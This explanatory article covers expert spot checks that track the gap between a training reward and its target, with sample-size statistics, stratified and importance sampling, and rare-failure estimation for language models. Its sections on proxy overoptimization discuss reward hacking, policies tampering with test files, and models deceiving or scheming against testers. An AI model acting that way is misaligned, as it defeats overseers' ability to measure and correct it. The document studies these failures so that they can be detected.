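# Spot checks with expert human labels for tracking the gap between a training reward and its target

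## What a gold-label spot check measures

A gold-label spot check tests whether the automatic score in an AI training run still tracks the quality that the developers want. At intervals during training, qualified people judge a small sample of the model's outputs, and the developers compare those judgments with the automatic scores for the same outputs. People cannot grade everything a model produces during training, so developers train against an automatic substitute, such as a model that predicts human preferences, a language model acting as judge, or a suite of software tests. Every substitute leaves out some part of what the developers want. As training pushes the score up, the model may learn to raise it without improving quality, and the score alone doesn't show whether this has happened. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once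 it becomes a target.

### The parts of a training run

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a typical setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They fine-tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series on example answers written by people. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In each round of the training that follows, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

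The policy is the chatbot, seen as a source of answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. The proxy reward is the score the reward model gives an answer. A gold label is a qualified person's fresh judgment of an answer, and it is the best available measure of the target. Gao and colleagues needed more labels than they could afford, so they used a larger reward model in place of people in their experiments.

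Developers also track how far the policy has moved since training began, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they sample answers from the current policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero at the start of training. For comparison, drawing 1,000 answers from the starting model and keeping only the highest-scoring one corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

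KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but someone has to read the answers to learn whether they have become better or worse. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a lot.

### The proxy–gold gap

Suppose the developers sample n outputs from a checkpoint. Output i has proxy score pᵢ and gold score gᵢ. The estimated proxy–gold gap is the average difference:

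gap = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − gᵢ)

A positive gap means the proxy overrates the policy. Drift is the gap at this checkpoint minus the gap at the previous one. Wang and colleagues define their "proxy gap" with the opposite sign, as the true objective minus the proxy.

The subtraction makes sense only if both scores are on the same scale, and raw scores almost never are. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of its outputs would not change its predictions. The expert, meanwhile, may be grading from 1 to 7.

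One remedy is to express both scores as win rates against a fixed reference. For each prompt the developers keep one answer from the starting policy. An expert reads that answer beside the checkpoint's answer, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. The gold score gᵢ is 1 if the checkpoint's answer wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie. On the proxy side, the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of preferences, turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

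pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of new answer − reward of reference answer)))

A lead of 2 points becomes an 88% chance of winning, whatever constant one adds to the rewards.

In an invented example, each spot check uses the same 200 prompts. At the fourth checkpoint, the reward model predicts a win rate of 74% and the experts prefer the new answers 64% of the time, so the gap is 10 points. At the fifth, the figures are 80% and 62%, so the gap is 18 points and the drift is 8 points. The win rate from the expert labels fell by 2 points, but this could easily be chance, because with 200 labels each of those win rates has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

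Win rates have weaknesses too. A reward model that is overconfident from the start may show a gap before anything has gone wrong. Gao and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each proxy to fit a held-out set of gold preferences. In a monitoring program, the developers should fit that scale once, early on, and keep it fixed, because refitting it at every checkpoint would hide some of the drift they want to measure. Win rates also miss faults that the reference answers share. If the starting policy already invented citations and the reward model already missed them, both win rates start at 50% and the gap starts at zero. Late in training, both rates may approach 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. A stronger reference solves that problem, but the developers then have to label one checkpoint against both references to keep the series continuous.

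### Level, change and the rate of a particular fault

A spot check can estimate the current size of the gap, how much the gap has changed since the last checkpoint, or how often the policy does a particular bad thing. A sample that suits one of these purposes may be nearly useless for another.

To estimate the current size of the gap, developers need a random sample of the current checkpoint's outputs on prompts like those it will receive in use. Hand-picked outputs bias the average unless the analyst corrects for how they were picked.

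Drift is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints helps, because some prompts are hard for the reward model to judge at any stage and their effect partly cancels. If the per-prompt gap has variance σ² at each checkpoint and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimated drift with n prompts per checkpoint is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for the same prompts and 2σ²/n for fresh ones. A correlation of one half therefore halves the number of labels needed for a given precision. The same experts should also judge old and new outputs in one shuffled batch. Otherwise, if the experts become stricter between checkpoints, the policy will seem to have become worse.

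Measuring the rate of a particular fault, such as a made-up source or a tampered test file, requires yes-or-no labels and usually a different sample. If the fault occurs once in 1,000 outputs, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing at least one case, so developers have to look for rare faults in outputs where they are likely. A fault this rare also barely changes the average gap. Even if the proxy scored every such output as a certain win and the experts scored every one as a loss, the gap would widen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

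### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The cause of the gap also affects what a spot check can catch. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on a 2017 post by Garrabrant, describes four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for noise, so the top-scoring answers are on average worse than their scores suggest. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data but stop being better beyond some length. Causal Goodhart occurs when the policy raises a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart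 occurs when an agent with different goals works against the measure.

The regressional case has a simple formula, and it contains a warning about how to read a spot check. Let the proxy equal the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues derive the gold score to expect at a given proxy score:

expected gold = mean gold + (proxy − mean proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

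If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two thirds of a rise in the proxy carries over to gold, so a 3-point rise in the proxy brings a 2-point rise in gold. The gap widens by a point even though the answers improve, so a widening gap alone is not a reason to stop training. The signal to stop is a gold average that has flattened or begun to fall while the proxy still rises. This kind of noise cannot make the gold average fall. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal failure.

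Extremal failure is the harder one to monitor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, notes that it is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases. A run of reassuring checks therefore gives limited evidence about the next one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, where the rare large errors lie, determines whether over-optimizing is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, and a small random sample will usually miss those errors.

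### The argument from continual correction

Even if every proxy is imperfect and strong optimization exposes the imperfection, training against a proxy need not lead to disaster. People can monitor the proxy and correct it whenever they see it diverge from the target.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, defended this view in an online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that designers need a way to change objectives quickly when problems surface, and gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took the same example as evidence for the opposite view, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day, and had presumably replaced it with another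 fixed one. The history fits both readings because Facebook did correct the objective, but after the system had been running at full scale. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suspected that part of the disagreement was about how small a chance of failure is acceptable.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the argument. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a machine's reward covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. One example is a recommender system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls as the machine takes resources from the unrewarded attributes. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives total value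 below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that trade-offs that are worthwhile at first stop being so, and that a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each step brings a real gain if the person can replace the proxy, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. The person must keep choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the machine must not move too far between interventions. They also assume that the machine is "efficient", meaning that it reduces a neglected attribute only when doing so improves the proxy. Without that assumption, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the machine off at once. The person in the model sees the state of the world exactly, whereas a spot check gives a noisy sample of it.

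Gao and colleagues roughly estimate how much it helps to retrain the reward model on fresh labels during chatbot training. If retraining divides a run into k equal stages, the final gold score should rise by an amount proportional to log k. Going from one stage to four would then raise the score as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate is an extrapolation and assumes that each new reward model fails at the same rate as the last. On this account, retraining does not reduce the regressional part of the gap.

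John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the argument fails when applied to advanced AI. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth, lists the objections: capabilities may jump suddenly, a system may deceive its testers, training may hide problems instead of removing them, and people may not know what to look for. The reply, which is about corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), concedes most of these points. It disputes only that failure is certain, and its author guesses that careful iteration has about an 11% chance of success.

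### What the argument needs

Continual correction works only if the divergence shows in the labels, someone sees it in time, and someone acts on it.

Whether it shows depends on where the error lies. The proxy's distance from the target has two parts:

proxy − target = (proxy − gold) + (gold − target)

A spot check estimates the first part and gives no information about the second. Gao and colleagues identify the second as a separate source of over-optimization, since labelers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Repeated correction can enlarge this part, because it trains away the faults that experts notice and leaves the ones they miss. *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI might go wrong, describes a slow catastrophe of this general type, in which machine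 learning makes people better at getting what they can measure.

Even people who are hopeful about correction accept this limit. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from inside Anthropic, reports that during 2025 simple changes to training data removed much of the bad behavior found by audits, which used AI investigators and an AI judge, not gold labels. It adds that current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce, and that this ability may not last. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which is also hopeful about repeated experiments, warns that alignment would be hard even to measure if models schemed against their testers.

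In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the speed of change multiplied by the time between interventions must stay within the region where raising the proxy still raises the target. It would therefore make sense to schedule checks by how far the policy has moved, with KL divergence as a rough measure, rather than by the calendar. The time experts take to return their labels also counts toward the interval, unless training pauses until the labels arrive.

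Acting on a spot check can mean stopping the run, going back to an earlier checkpoint, or retraining the reward model on the new labels. Retraining can go wrong, since Wang and colleagues warn that when policy and evaluator adapt to each other over many rounds, they often converge on shared blind spots. The people in charge must also be willing to make the correction. Russell doubted that they always would be, arguing that nobody could switch off Facebook's system because it was part of a company built to maximize profit.

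## How many random labels a mean gap or a rare failure needs

A few hundred random labels can reveal a fall in quality of 10 or 15 points, but they give almost no information about a fault that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. Both estimates assume that the expert labels are correct and that the developers sample outputs at random, fix the sample size in advance, and test once.

### The standard error of a mean gap

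Write dᵢ = pᵢ − gᵢ for the gap on one output and s for the standard deviation of these gaps. If the n outputs are independent, the variance of their sum is n × s². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = s / √n

A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

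For the gold win rate on its own, each label is 0 or 1, and the standard deviation is s = √(w(1 − w)), where w is the true win rate. It is largest when w is 50%, where it equals ½. At that win rate, 100 labels give a standard error of 5 points and an interval of about ±10 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels, so an interval of ±5 points takes about 400.

The gap can have a smaller error than the win rate because a good proxy accounts for some of the variation between answers. The variance of the gap is s² = Var(p) + Var(g) − 2Cov(p, g). Suppose the win rate is 50%, and the proxy's predicted probabilities are accurate and vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points. Then s² = 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, and 100 labels give ±8.5 points. If the proxy gives every answer nearly the same score, s stays at about ½, the value used in the calculations below. Proxy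 scores on unlabeled outputs can reduce the error further. However, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that using one set of human labels to correct the scores of two models can rank them in the wrong order with high apparent confidence.

The formula fails when outputs come in groups, such as several questions about one document. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the simple standard error with one that allows for groups. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error that allowed for groups was three times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. A spot check that takes ten outputs from each of 20 conversations may likewise be far less precise than one with 200 independent outputs.

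### Detecting a change between checkpoints

With n fresh prompts at each checkpoint, the standard error of the change is √(2s²/n), the square root of the variance given earlier. Developers who accept a 5% rate of false alarms treat a change as real when the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true change were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, or "80% power", the true change δ must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives:

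n = 2.80² × 2s² / δ²

Detecting a 5-point change in a win rate near 50% takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 labels from each checkpoint. A 10-point change takes about 390 from each, and a 2-point change about 9,800. Developers who want to detect only a fall can use a one-sided test at the 5% level, which lowers the requirement for 5 points to about 1,240.

With 200 labels per checkpoint, developers have an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as 14 points. They can easily miss a fall of 5 or 10 points, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that quality hasn't fallen.

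### Labeling the same prompts at both checkpoints

Repeating the prompts lowers this error, as noted earlier, and the developers can calculate the saving from the change on each prompt. If cᵢ is the change in the score on prompt i, the standard error of the mean change is the standard deviation of cᵢ divided by √n. For win-or-lose labels, let a be the share of prompts on which the policy went from winning to losing, and b the share on which it went from losing to winning. Each cᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, with variance a + b − (a − b)². The number of prompts needed is:

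n = 7.85 × (a + b − δ²) / δ², where δ = a − b

Suppose the new checkpoint loses on 15% of all prompts where the old one won, and wins on 10% of all prompts where the old one lost. The win rate falls by 5 points, and the formula gives 777 prompts instead of 1,570. If the verdict changed on only 10% of prompts, with the same net fall, 306 would be enough. The same method works for the gap, with cᵢ as the change in the gap on prompt i. In the earlier invented run, the gap widened by 8 points on 200 prompts. That drift would be 1.6 standard errors with fresh prompts, which could easily be chance, but 2.3 with repeated prompts and a correlation of one half.

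Pairing can realistically cut the number of labels needed by about half. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to that of a single model's score, which is half the variance two separate samples would give. Some of the remaining noise comes from the policy, which may answer the same prompt well on one try and badly on the next.

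Averaging over several tries reduces this noise. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs that started from the same checkpoint were tested on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis, and 3.5 after Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Software tests graded those answers, so the extra tries took no expert time. When people do the labeling, it is better to label answers to new prompts than more answers to the same prompts. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, using one answer to each of 1,980 questions would lower it to 4.2 points.

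### Small samples in published evaluations

Human evaluations have often been too small to detect the differences researchers were looking for. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed rating studies from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 69% of comparisons used 100 items or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale in machine translation takes 10,000 perfect judgments.

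Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds the same problem with newer models and concludes that inconclusive human evaluations frequently reflect too few judgments rather than equal models. When a person sees both models' answers and picks one, detecting a preference with 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance of the true preference rate from 50%. A true rate of 55% therefore takes about 1,050. Lee looked at pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers. In 17.6% of these pairs, the preference was within 10 points of an even split, where the formula requires at least 263 votes.

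Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, which is risky because a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which leads to a requirement of 731 judgments, but the 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. Planning for the smallest change that would alter the developers' decision is safer.

A very small sample also puts a minimum on the difference that can be significant. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) uses the exact McNemar test, which counts only the tasks on which two agents' results differ and computes how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each difference were equally likely to favor either agent. Five differences in the same direction have a two-sided probability of 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.3%, and six have 3.1%, so significance at the 5% level takes at least six.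 On the paper's 48 software-repair tasks, six tasks are 12.5 points. One run that cost $34.16 scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $170.78, and the difference was still not significant. Across seven benchmarks, the test could not distinguish the two agents in 27 of 35 steps up to a more expensive and higher-scoring agent. By the same test, a fall of less than 6 points can never be significant in a spot check that repeats the same 100 prompts.

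Some errors do not shrink as labels are added. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents over three runs each. On four of six model set-ups, the gap between the best and worst agent was about as large as the gap between two runs of the same agent. The study estimates that detecting the widest gaps it observed would take about 20 to 66 runs per agent. Likewise, a precise spot check of one training run does not show whether the same recipe would drift in another. If the proxy is a language model judge, it can add further errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that standard errors that ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. In its Chatbot Arena data, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because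 the intervals narrowed while the error from the judge and prompt stayed the same.

A null test can expose some of these problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Developers could have experts label two batches from one checkpoint without telling them that the batches share a source. If the procedure often shows a change, its error bars are too narrow.

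### Rare failures

Suppose the experts label n random outputs and find no failure of a given kind. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", after 200 labels without a failure, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which still allows up to about 15,000 failures in a million outputs.

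The same equation gives the number of labels needed to see a failure. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000, labels. One failure is too few to estimate the rate well. Estimating it to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 failures, and so about 96,000 labels. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 1,000 with 80% power, developers would need about 23,500 labels from each checkpoint, 15 times as many as they would need to detect a 5-point change in the win rate.

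A few hundred random labels are therefore reasonable for tracking a mean gap but very poor for finding rare failures. With 300 prompts labeled at both checkpoints and a correlation of one half, developers have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point fall in the win rate. A 1-in-1,000 failure has a 26% chance of appearing at least once among the new checkpoint's 300 outputs.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 by first making the failures more common, then labeling 1,024 outputs for each estimate. When it used its labels for direct random sampling instead, it found no failures for most of the targets. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) aims to verify accuracy as high as 99.999%, for which the rule of three would require 300,000 labeled outputs with no errors.

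### Intervals for small counts

The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors is unreliable when the experts find only a few failures. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values is roughly normally distributed. When a sample is expected to contain only a few failures, the distribution of their count is far from normal, because the count cannot fall below zero and has a long tail above. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so it gives a standard error of zero when the sample contains no failures.

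The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. If the experts find k failures, its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. The Wilson interval is an approximation that keeps every rate r for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at r. These are the 95% intervals for 200 labels:

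| Failures found | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% to 4.7% | 1.1% to 5.7% | 0.8% to 5.7% |

With no failures in the sample, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 1.8%. The rule of three gives 1.5% because it puts the whole 5% error probability on one side, while the exact interval splits it between two.

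*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the normal 95% interval in simulations with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 labels, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The interval is much less reliable for rare failures. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, 82% of random samples of 200 contain no failure and produce an interval from 0% to 0%, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 18% of the time.

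Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. The choice makes little difference to an upper limit on the rate of a dangerous fault, as the table shows. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson, after simulations with samples of 15 to 100. For paired yes-or-no labels, Arawjo found that an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price held up better in the worst cases than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which resample the data many times to estimate the error. On paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo also cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

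### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The rule of three covers one kind of failure, which the experts must be able to recognize. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead bound the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. They tested their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had found 538 kinds of failure. At the start, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind was about 15%. The method needed 3,045 labeled sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this chance had dropped below 10%.

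Even a much lower figure would not reflect how severe the failures are, because the method counts a trivial new failure the same as a catastrophic one. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if a single failure can do unlimited harm. An event too rare to appear in any feasible sample could still do more harm than all the failures that do appear.

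## Stratified, importance and adversarial sampling

Experts can find more failures with the same number of labels if they look where failures are likely. To estimate the overall failure rate from such a sample, developers have to know each output's chance of being selected and correct for it. Stratified and importance sampling allow this correction. An adversarial search usually doesn't, although it can find failures that wouldn't appear in any random sample developers could afford to label.

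### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, developers sort the outputs into groups before labeling, draw a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by the group's size. An automatic check can define the groups. For example, a script might flag answers with citations it cannot look up, or code that edits a test file. Let group h contain a share Wₕ of all outputs, and suppose that experts label nₕ of them and that the labels have standard deviation sₕ. Then:

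estimated failure rate = Σ Wₕ × (share of failures among the labels from group h)

variance = Σ Wₕ² × sₕ² / nₕ

A poor flag makes the grouping less useful, but it does not bias the estimate, because every output still belongs to a group and every group gets its proper weight.

The developers still have to divide their n labels among the groups. One more label in group h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²sₕ²/nₕ². If this benefit differed between two groups, moving a label to the group with the larger benefit would lower the variance. The best division therefore makes the benefit equal in every group, which requires nₕ to be proportional to Wₕsₕ. This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives a standard error of (Σ Wₕsₕ)/√n.

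Suppose a check flags 5% of outputs. Flagged outputs fail 10% of the time and the rest fail 0.1% of the time, so the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.30 in the flagged group and 0.032 in the other. Multiplying by group size gives 0.015 and 0.030, so a third of the labels should go to the flagged group. These are the results with 400 labels:

| Design | Flagged outputs labeled | Unflagged outputs labeled | Standard error (percentage points) |
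|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 380 | 0.38 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 20 | 380 | 0.37 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 133 | 267 | 0.23 |
| Stratified, mostly flagged outputs | 360 | 40 | 0.48 |

A simple random sample would need about 1,170 labels to match Neyman allocation. Spending 360 labels on flagged outputs, more than Neyman allocation would, is worse than sampling at random, because the remaining 40 labels are too few for the unflagged outputs, which make up 95% of the total.

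Even with Neyman allocation, the experts have a 77% chance of finding no failures among the 267 unflagged outputs. If they find none, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 1.1% by the rule of three, and the group would then contain about twice as many failures as the flagged group. Developers should therefore report a separate upper limit for the unflagged group.

Neyman allocation also requires the standard deviations in advance. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call it optimal in theory but generally infeasible for monitoring, because estimating each group's variance would itself take many labels. Developers who label every checkpoint could use the failure rates from the previous one, but these will be outdated if the policy has just learned a new shortcut. If the failure rate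 among unflagged outputs had risen to 1%, the split of 133 and 267 would be hardly better than random sampling. The rule also assumes a fixed number of labels, and it can be a poor choice for sequential tests.

Stratification helps much less with an average such as the win rate, because the groups usually have similar standard deviations. If the policy wins 70% of the time on half of the prompts and 40% on the other half, stratifying saves about 9% of the labels.

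### Importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the groups with a suspicion score for each output. Developers draw suspicious outputs more often, then weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Let pᵢ be the probability of drawing output i in a simple random sample and qᵢ its probability in the audit, and let zᵢ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ zᵢ × pᵢ/qᵢ

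A failure that the audit was five times as likely to draw counts as one fifth of a failure. The same formula estimates the proxy–gold gap if dᵢ replaces zᵢ.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested this on six classification tasks, using existing labels to simulate audits. For most tasks, the suspicion score came from the classifier's uncertainty or confidence. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, importance sampling with 100 labels reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 7.8 compared with random sampling. Combining it with strata raised the factor to 9.0. The method is less reliable when the score predicts errors poorly. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

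These gains are savings in labels, because each draw in a real audit would need one. A training run is harder to audit than a fixed classifier, because the policy is learning to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly, possibly with no sign of uncertainty. The suspicion score should therefore come at least partly from a source other than the reward model, although a very high reward-model score can itself be a reason for suspicion.

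The estimate can be far off when the sampler rarely draws a certain kind of failure. Suppose developers trust the flag in the earlier example so much that they take 99% of their 400 labels from flagged outputs. Each unflagged output then has a weight of 0.95/0.01, or 95. Now suppose the policy learns a shortcut that the flag misses, and 1% of unflagged outputs fail. The true failure rate is 1.45%. Only about four labels go to unflagged outputs, so 96% of such audits find none of the new failures and give an estimate of about 0.5%, with an apparent standard error below 0.1 points. In the other 4%, a single new failure adds 24 points to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, because a few very high estimates balance the many low ones, but any single audit is of little use.

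Developers can prevent this by drawing a share α of the sample at random from all outputs. Then qᵢ is at least α × pᵢ, so no weight can exceed 1/α. If a quarter of the labels are drawn at random, the largest possible weight is 4, and one failure among 400 labels can move the estimate by at most 1 percentage point.

### Rare events in language models

Some failures are so rare that the available outputs may not include any. Several methods from 2026 therefore change how the outputs are produced. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests they had been trained to refuse, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely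 word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

To estimate these probabilities from fewer answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

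Very large weights are a particular danger here, because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the unsafe version does, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. Angell and colleagues can blend some of the original model's predictions into the unsafe version at every token, so that it can produce anything the original can. This keeps the weights finite, but caps them less tightly than drawing a share of whole answers from the original model would.

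Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model instead. They adjust a copy of the original in small steps to strengthen a signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a particular word. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original so that it doesn't produce the failure in only one easy way. They tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a given token in a short text, so they could calculate accurate reference probabilities as low as 1 in a billion.

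For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, iterative unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. Still, with 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events typically fell only within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For more common events, training uses more computation than it saves. Estimating the probability of one event, which was 0.26%, took about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling.

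Yang and colleagues also warn that the usual check on importance sampling, which measures how evenly the observed weights are spread, can give a good result even when the sampler misses whole kinds of failure. A failure that never appears in the sample contributes no weight to the check.

Weighted ensembles avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and give each an equal share of the total probability. At intervals they pause and group the unfinished answers, at first by the model's internal activations and later by a failure score. They copy some answers and drop others until each group has about the same number. The answers in a group share its total probability equally, which keeps the final estimate unbiased.

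In one test, a small story-writing model had about a 12-in-a-million chance of continuing a given prompt with a toxic story. With 14,336 stories per estimate, one version of the method averaged 12.5 in a million over 40 runs. The standard deviation between runs was 21 in a million, about what plain sampling would give with twice as many stories. Efficiency depends heavily on the grouping. A version with random groups and a version that used only the failure score were both less efficient than plain sampling.

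Liu and colleagues then broadened the definition of a toxic story and recalculated the rate from the same samples. Two methods whose sampling was targeted at the original definition, including Angell and colleagues' method, now gave estimates about 60% too low. The weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%. This matters for spot checks because experts often recognize a new kind of failure only after they have read some outputs.

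In all these experiments, word matching, classifiers or LLM judges detected the failures, so the demonstrated savings are in generated outputs and computation. If experts did the judging, the method of Angell and colleagues would save labels too, but it would still need 313,000 of them, for 1,000 answers to each of 313 requests. The toxic-story estimate would need 14,336 labels for a single prompt. Iterative unalignment would need only 128 labels per estimate after training, but the training requires an automatic signal that already points toward the failure.

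Automatic detection also limits how rare a failure these methods can measure. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about 100 to 1. A few hundred expert labels are better used to check the judge, both on outputs it passed and on those it flagged.

### Searching for outputs that fool the proxy

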